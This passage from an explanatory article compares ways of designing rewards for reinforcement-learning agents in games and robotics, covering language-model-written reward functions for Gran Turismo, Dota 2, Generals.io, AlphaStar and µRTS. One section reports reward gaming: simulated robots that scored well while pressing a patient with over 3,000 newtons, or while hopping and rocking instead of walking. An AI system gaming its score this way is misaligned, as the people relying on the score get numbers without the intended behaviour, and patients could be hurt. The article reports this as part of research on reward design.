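The measure of success was the list of figures in the prompt. These figures describe the goal fairly well, but a car that swerved all the way round the track would still have good figures if it was fast and stayed on the road. Afonso and colleagues acknowledge that the figures can miss things obvious in a video. They also tried showing a model single images of the car, but found this too unreliable.

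### Language models that write the reward

Ma and colleagues built a system in which language models wrote whole reward functions for Gran Turismo 7, including the terms and the weights, from the one-line goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system also had a description of the data the game provides about the cars and the track, but not the game's code.

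In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter based on the trajectory alignment coefficient kept five of them, and the system trained an agent on each for a fifth of the usual time. GPT-4.1 compared the five agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system ranked them from these comparisons. One of the researchers then watched the top-ranked agent and described its faults in writing, and GPT-4o used the comments to write the next ten reward functions. After four rounds, the system trained agents on the final reward function for the usual time.

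Ma and colleagues ran this process ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. One wrote a single reward function per round, so there were no alternatives to filter or compare. The other replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's. An agent counted as valid if its contact with other cars and its time off the course stayed within limits taken from GT Sophy.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
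|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Three wins in ten against a reward function that experts had refined over years is a strong result, but the researchers tested only one car on one track, against the game's built-in drivers. Each search also took about 40 days of machine time for its 20 shorter runs, estimated from the ten days needed for full training, although the system could train the five agents in a round at the same time.

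Human comments made a large difference to whether the agents drove cleanly. Without them, the reward functions tended to drift from round to round, and seven of the ten final agents broke the limits. It seems likely that a language model's summary of the driving left out faults that a person would have pointed out, though newer models might miss fewer of them. GPT-4.1's comparisons don't explain the difference, since both versions used them and they matched human choices 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as people matched one another.

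The model agreed with people 71 per cent of the time when given driving data alone and 63 per cent when given video alone, even though the people had judged from video.

### How close the rewards were to the human design

The generated reward functions shared many ideas with GT Sophy's. All 200 rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track, or did something equivalent. To measure the similarity more exactly, Ma and colleagues calculated the rewards each function would give for the same recorded driving and correlated them with GT Sophy's rewards. They then examined whether agents trained on the more similar functions finished higher.

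The correlation between similarity and finishing place was −0.177. Places run from 0 for first to 19 for last, so agents with more human-like rewards tended to finish slightly higher, but similarity accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in places. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewards designed by people are not necessarily the best.

The figure is limited evidence for that. It comes from the agents that trained for a fifth of the usual time, so it partly reflects how quickly agents learn from each reward function. A correlation over recorded driving may also predict behaviour poorly. Progress happens on every step and collisions are rare, so two functions could agree almost perfectly on the recordings and still give very different rewards for a crash.

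Another of their experiments fits this explanation. By changing only the weights, they could make almost any of the generated functions correlate nearly perfectly with the best one. This suggests that the models had chosen suitable terms and that the functions mostly needed better weights. They then tried the new weights in two functions that had produced poor agents. One function produced better agents, while the other produced agents that finished higher but also had more collisions.

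### Why the filter needed more data

The alignment filter probably contributed little to these results. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient could predict which of two reward functions would train the preferred agent, but it was clearly better than guessing only with about 100 preferences or more. Each round added ten preferences, one for each pair of the five agents, so the filter had none in the first round and only 30 by the last.

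If a reward function orders n pairs at random, its coefficient averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. That is 0.32 for 10 pairs, 0.18 for 30 and 0.1 for 100. Picking the five best of ten functions with 10 preferences therefore depends more on luck than on quality, unless some of the functions are very bad. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, by contrast, 12 ranked trajectories formed 66 pairs, the ranking contained no mistakes, and the task was much simpler.

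The filter learns only from GPT-4.1's preferences, so it can discard a good reward function if GPT-4.1 misjudges the resulting behaviour. More preferences would make the filter more consistent but would not correct these errors.

### High scores without the intended behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests language models as reward designers more broadly, on simulated robots instead of games. It implements 14 published methods and compares six of them, though not the Gran Turismo system, with equal amounts of training. It also tests 30 features of such methods by switching them on and off. Only four clearly helped, all simple, such as keeping the best version of an agent from each training run and summarising the results for the model. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the models mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the structure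 of the reward.

Most of these methods chose between reward functions by the score that came with each task, and some agents scored well without doing what anyone would want. One robot that had to scratch a patient's itchy arm earned a good score but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. Of the 67 agents trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine got at least three-quarters of the available score, but two of the researchers rated videos of the agents and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. A better search could not have fixed this, because the score didn't require walking.

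Replacing the score with a judge that watches videos creates other problems. On simple tasks with a robot arm, the researchers' ratings of whether the robot had succeeded correlated at 0.78 with the official score. The correlation was 0.36 for robots that help patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Some important details, such as how hard a robot presses, are difficult to see. In some videos, the camera angle hid whether the robot had completed the task. A vision model scored these videos anyway, and the researchers found the problem only when they watched the videos themselves.

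## Training on wins and losses alone

All these ways of tuning weights assume that the agent needs event rewards. If it could learn from wins and losses alone, the designer would have no weights to set, and the agent could earn reward only by winning. In the attempts described so far, agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing in Quake III and hardly anything in µRTS, and Li and colleagues found the same reward too sparse for their fighting games. These failures don't prove that event rewards are necessary, because the agents might have succeeded with more games or another way of finding their first wins.

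### Dota 2 without event rewards

In 2018, OpenAI trained its one-against-one Dota bot with rewards only for winning or losing, without its usual rewards for last hits, kills and similar events. Training took about ten times as long, and progress slowed for a while in the middle. The bot still reached 70 on the TrueSkill scale, roughly the level of a semi-professional player, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot.

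On the scale that OpenAI later used for the five-player game, a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of games. If the same was true here, the best bot would have beaten the one trained only on wins and losses about 97 per cent of the time. Some of that gap may not be due to rewards, because OpenAI compared a single experiment with the best bot it had built. The experiment ran on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, while OpenAI Five was using 128,000 cores and 256 graphics processors.

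Berner and colleagues later ran a small-scale test in the five-player game with an agent rewarded only for the result. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, far below the final OpenAI Five but well above the 105 of OpenAI's hand-written program, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs. The researchers were surprised that the agent did so well, although it needed far more games than an agent with the full reward list. When they watched it play, it seemed weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the match. Credit assignment is easiest at that stage because fewer decisions separate a fight from the result.

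The two agents in this test also had different horizons. The agent with event rewards had a horizon of 180 seconds, and the one without them had an hour. The table shows how much of a win's value remains at different times before the match ends.

| Time until the win | Weight with a 180-second horizon | Weight with a one-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 10 minutes | 0.04 | 0.85 |
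| 45 minutes | 0.0000003 | 0.47 |

With the shorter horizon, an agent rewarded only for winning would have had almost nothing to learn from until the last few minutes of the game. The longer horizon gave it a reasonable chance, but it also makes the return noisier, so some of the slowdown may come from noise rather than from the missing event rewards. Separating the two effects would have required training agents with each reward at each horizon.

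Even so, OpenAI had good reason to keep the event rewards. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. If removing the event rewards had slowed it down as much as it slowed the one-against-one bot, the same training would have taken nearly five years. The tests show that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 competently from wins and losses alone. It is unknown whether such an agent could reach the level of the world champions, because OpenAI did not train one for long enough to find out.

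### Two agents for Generals.io

The clearest evidence comes from Generals.io, a much simpler browser-based strategy game. Two players start on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, each with a base called a general, and the first to capture the other's general wins. Every cell a player owns produces a new unit every 25 seconds. A player can also spend 40 to 50 units to capture a castle, which then produces one unit a second. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and units.

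Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, describe an agent called zero v3, which first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved through self-play. Besides the result, its reward included a potential based on three comparisons with the opponent:

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles.

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because of the logarithm, having twice as much land as the opponent raises the potential by as much as having half as much lowers it.

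Straka and Schmid added one training component at a time and played 2,000 games between each pair of agents. The table shows how often the agent in each row beat the agent in each column.

| Agent | Against imitation only | Against self-play added | Against shaping added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play added | 68.8% | | |
| Shaping added | 73.6% | 71.9% | |
| Several past opponents added | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

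Without shaping, the agent played very aggressively, spending most of its time gathering an army and attacking, but experienced players could fend off its attacks. The shaped agent built up its land and castles, took fewer risks, and beat the unshaped agent in 71.9 per cent of games. But against the agent that only imitated people, shaping raised the win rate by just five percentage points, so it seems to have helped mostly against the unshaped agent's aggressive style. Since the researchers compared one agent of each kind, luck in training could also account for some of the difference.

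Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the difference in style must come from when training stopped. With more training, the unshaped agent might have learned that its attacks were too risky.

Straka and Schmid then worked with Viliam Lisý on an agent that learned without reward shaping or human games to imitate. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the agent started from random parameters, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and trained for seven days on four graphics processors. Rewards were not discounted, so an eventual win counted in full even at the first move. Its self-play games lasted about 730 moves, or six minutes at normal speed.

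The agent played on the public ladder for two months in 2026 and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also beat zero v3 by 22 games to 1, with the one loss due to a connection failure.

These results show that an agent can become superhuman at Generals.io without event rewards, but not that shaping held zero v3 back. The new agent also had a different kind of network and much more training (672 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 hours of self-play for zero v3). It played with its parameters averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which made it stronger.

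For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained eight smaller agents on 18-by-18 boards, four with shaping and four without. The agents were otherwise alike, and each shaped agent shared a random seed with an unshaped one. The potential depended only on land and army size. It reached its maximum of 0.6 when the agent had 30 per cent more land and 60 per cent more units than its opponent, and it was zero at the end of the game.

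| Training rounds completed | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 | Shaped agents behind on average |
| 2,500 to 6,000 | Shaped agents ahead in all four pairs |
| 5,000 (24 hours) | Shaped agents ahead by 149 Elo on average, winning 75% of direct games |
| 10,000 (48 hours) | Shaped agents ahead by 93 Elo on average, winning 65% of direct games |

The average after 48 hours combines different results. The shaped agent's lead had disappeared in two pairs, where the agents were within 2 Elo of each other, but was still 152 and 219 Elo in the other two.

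The researchers suggest that the advantage of shaping shrinks further with more training, and their final agent played about 15 times as many moves as the agents in this test. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't train a full-size agent with shaping. It is plausible because both rewards have the same best policy, but we don't know how long the slower agents need to catch up. Four pairs are also too few to rule out that some unshaped runs get stuck for a very long time.

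The experiment is weaker evidence about rewards like OpenAI Five's, which do change the best policy. An agent trained with such rewards could learn faster than one trained on wins and losses alone and still end up worse. No published experiment has trained Dota agents with and without event rewards for long enough to see whether this happens.

### Moving the bases closer together

The 2026 agent still needed help to win its first games. The generals start at least 17 steps apart on a full-size map, and the researchers found that training directly on such maps failed because an untrained agent almost never captures the enemy's general. A unit that picks one of four directions at random has a one-in-16 chance of following a given two-step route, but only about a one-in-17-billion chance of following a given 17-step route. The real odds of a capture are better because there are many possible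 routes and many attempts, but they still fall sharply with distance.

Training therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart. The distance increased in four stages, to 4 to 8 steps, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and 17 to 28. The agent advanced a stage once it won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

Like a reward for approaching the enemy, this schedule lets a beginner experience winning. A designer still has to choose the distances and the 60 per cent threshold, but a poor choice does less lasting harm than a poor event reward, because the reward is the same at every stage and the agent finishes its training on the real game. The early stages may also explain why shaping didn't help at first, since an agent has little use for a larger territory when the enemy's general is three steps away.

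The schedule requires a game that the designer can rearrange. In Dota 2, placing the two ancients side by side would leave out the lanes, towers and long build-up that make up most of a match, so a designer might need many more intermediate stages.

The agent's inputs also contain a lot of knowledge about the game. The network receives maps of every castle and general the agent has seen, the last known size of each enemy army, and how long ago the agent saw it. Other inputs show how far the game is through the cycle in which land produces units, and how the opponent's land and army have changed over the last 512 moves. The program also rules out illegal moves. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn what to remember, but it still has to learn that castles and land are worth having.

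OpenAI's five-player agent relied on hand-written rules to decide which items the heroes bought, in what order they learned their abilities and what the courier did. An agent trained only on results therefore didn't have to learn a sensible order for buying items, which would have been hard with only one win or loss per match. Berner and colleagues say they had meant to hand more of these decisions to the agent over time, but each one took engineering work and sometimes made training unstable. An agent could quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never find the few situations in which it helped.

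### Human games in AlphaStar

An agent can also reach its first wins by imitating people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked StarCraft II players. Its main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting.

The researchers doubted that random exploration could discover good strategies in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to take thousands of steps in a sensible order before seeing any benefit.

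AlphaStar therefore started by learning to predict the moves in 971,000 human games. This alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it was penalised when its action probabilities moved away from those it had learned from the human games. In some games, it also received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game.

One of these rewards concerned the build order, the first 20 buildings and units that the human player had made. It used the edit distance between this list and AlphaStar's own, which is the number of items one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other. A second reward compared which units, buildings and upgrades had appeared during the game. Each reward was active a quarter of the time and had its own value function. The version that played against people online received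 no strategy to follow.

AlphaStar thus had rewards for events other than winning, but its designers didn't have to decide how many points a barracks was worth. That value came from human games and varied from game to game. The designers still chose to compare the first 20 items and decided how strongly to reward a match.

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human games contributed. They ran the tests on one map, with one pairing of StarCraft's three races and 10 billion steps of training.

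| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies and rewards for following them | 1,540 |

On this scale, an opponent that never acts scores 0 and the easiest opponent built into StarCraft scores 418, so the agent barely learned to play without human games. The build orders and the rewards for following them added 140 points at the end, much less than the 380 points the penalty added.

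In the test, the agent had a fixed amount of training and no substitute for the human games, such as a series of easier maps, so the test doesn't show that StarCraft is too hard to learn from wins and losses alone. It also doesn't show whether a list of event rewards would have worked as well as the human data.

Relying on human games can restrict an agent in much the same way as event rewards. Throughout training, AlphaStar received a penalty whenever it played in a way that people don't. Such a penalty makes the best strategy harder to find if no human uses that strategy. The penalty also requires a large collection of games by good players, which a studio doesn't have for an unreleased game.

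### Paying with more games

The remaining substitute for event rewards is more experience, which is practical only if the game runs fast enough. The first Generals.io simulator ran at about 3,500 moves a second on a 12-core processor. The final 2026 agent trained on roughly 40 billion moves, which would have taken that simulator more than four months. The new simulator can run at over 40 million moves a second on one graphics processor, so nearly all of the seven-day training run was spent running and training the network.

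A commercial game usually can't be sped up like this. According to OpenAI, Dota's own code takes milliseconds to advance one frame, while a chess or Go program takes nanoseconds. Event rewards are therefore most valuable in games that are slow to simulate, where needing ten times as much training can make a project impossible.

This helps explain why event rewards are still common. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for µRTS, a small game by comparison, but still rewarded it for collecting resources, constructing buildings, attacking and producing military units, as well as for the result of the game.

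### Fading out the event rewards

A designer can also use event rewards early in training and remove them later. These rewards guide the agent at first, but by the end it is rewarded only for winning. This is closer to how Skinner trained the pigeon.

µRTS shows why the last part of training matters. Huang and colleagues found that different runs usually earned almost the same total of shaped rewards, while their records of wins and losses could be drastically different. Once an agent has learned to collect the event rewards, they no longer help to separate a good player from a poor one, and only the result does.

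*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the annual µRTS competition. It learned from three rewards. The first was a list of event rewards much like Huang and colleagues', except that combat units that took longer to build earned more. The second tracked the difference in value between the two armies, and the third was the result of the game.

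Each reward had its own value function and its own discount factor. For every action, the program calculated three advantages and combined them:

A = w₁ A(events) + w₂ A(army) + w₃ A(result).

Training had several phases. The weights stayed fixed within each phase and changed linearly between phases. Event rewards had most of the weight at the start, and the game's result had most or all of it by the end.

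Suppose harvesting another resource has an advantage of 0.5 when measured by event rewards but −0.2 when measured by the result, because it delays a winning attack. With weights of 0.8 for events and 0.2 for the result, the combined advantage is 0.36, and training makes harvesting more likely. With the weights reversed, it is −0.06, and training makes harvesting less likely. If the weight shifts from events to the result during training, the agent can first learn to harvest and later learn when to stop.

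Keeping separate value functions makes the change smoother. If a single value function predicted the combined reward, every change in the weights would make its predictions wrong, and the agent would learn from bad estimates until the value function adjusted. Leenders and colleagues use the same arrangement to balance playing well against following commands, and point out that each value function keeps the same target when the weights change.

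The first version of RAISocketAI won 91 per cent of its games against a standard set of opponents, but only 20 per cent against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 competition. Goodfriend then trained it for three more rounds. In the first, half the games were against CoacAI. In the other two, that half was split between CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner, and the reward came mainly from the result of the game. After this, the agent won 98 per cent of its games overall and about 90 per cent against each champion.

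That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much came from fading out the event rewards. The agent also trained against the opponents it later faced in the tests, and Goodfriend changed the network and its list of permitted moves. He didn't train a version that kept the event rewards to the end of training.

The schedule changed direction when Goodfriend adapted the agent to three unusual maps. Training started with the reward for the result, moved to a mixture of result and event rewards, and then went back to the result alone. On one large map, the win rate rose from below 10 per cent to over 90. An agent that already plays fairly well elsewhere can still benefit from event rewards when it has to learn something new.

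Other designers have changed the rewards when they changed the game. According to Goodfriend, the winner of the first Lux AI competition, another strategy contest, trained with shaped rewards on a small map and then only on wins and losses on larger ones. This combines fading with starting on an easier version of the game.

After the competition, Goodfriend tried to do without the event rewards and their schedule. He trained a new agent to imitate games played by earlier competition programs, and used the same games to train its value function to predict which positions led to wins. The agent then had useful estimates from the start of reinforcement learning and could train on results alone. But those earlier programs were written by hand, so the new agent still depended on human ideas about how to play µRTS.

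### Habits that outlast the rewards

A behaviour taught by an event reward can persist after the reward is removed. An agent learns only from actions it tries, and a trained policy gives most alternatives a very low probability. Suppose a better opening requires ten unusual choices in a row, and the agent makes each one time in a hundred. It will play the whole opening once in 10²⁰ games. If the first few choices lower its chance of winning unless the rest follow, training will make them even rarer.

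Goodfriend's schedule may increase this risk. As he shifted the reward from events to the game's result, he also lowered the learning rate and reduced the incentive to try random actions. Both changes help an agent refine its current play but make it less likely to replace an old habit. A designer could remove the event rewards earlier, while the agent is still exploring, but if the agent can't yet win regularly, it faces the original problem of learning from a sparse reward.

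There is some evidence that early habits last. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments with action guidance, the main agent picked up its guide's habit of harvesting first. OpenAI Five eventually learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind, but Berner and colleagues report that it kept many of its early characteristics, including a heavy reliance on group battles. The OpenAI Five result is only suggestive, because the event rewards stayed in place and group battles may simply be a good way to play.

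Stronger evidence that an agent's history can limit it comes from OpenAI Five's heavy defeat by Rerun, an agent trained from scratch on the final version of the game. OpenAI Five had been through more than twenty changes to its game, network and training, any of which could have left it with lasting habits. An agent whose event rewards fade out goes through a similar change. The most direct way to check whether it has kept a bad habit is to train another agent from the start on wins and losses alone and compare the two, but this takes the training time that the event rewards were supposed to save.
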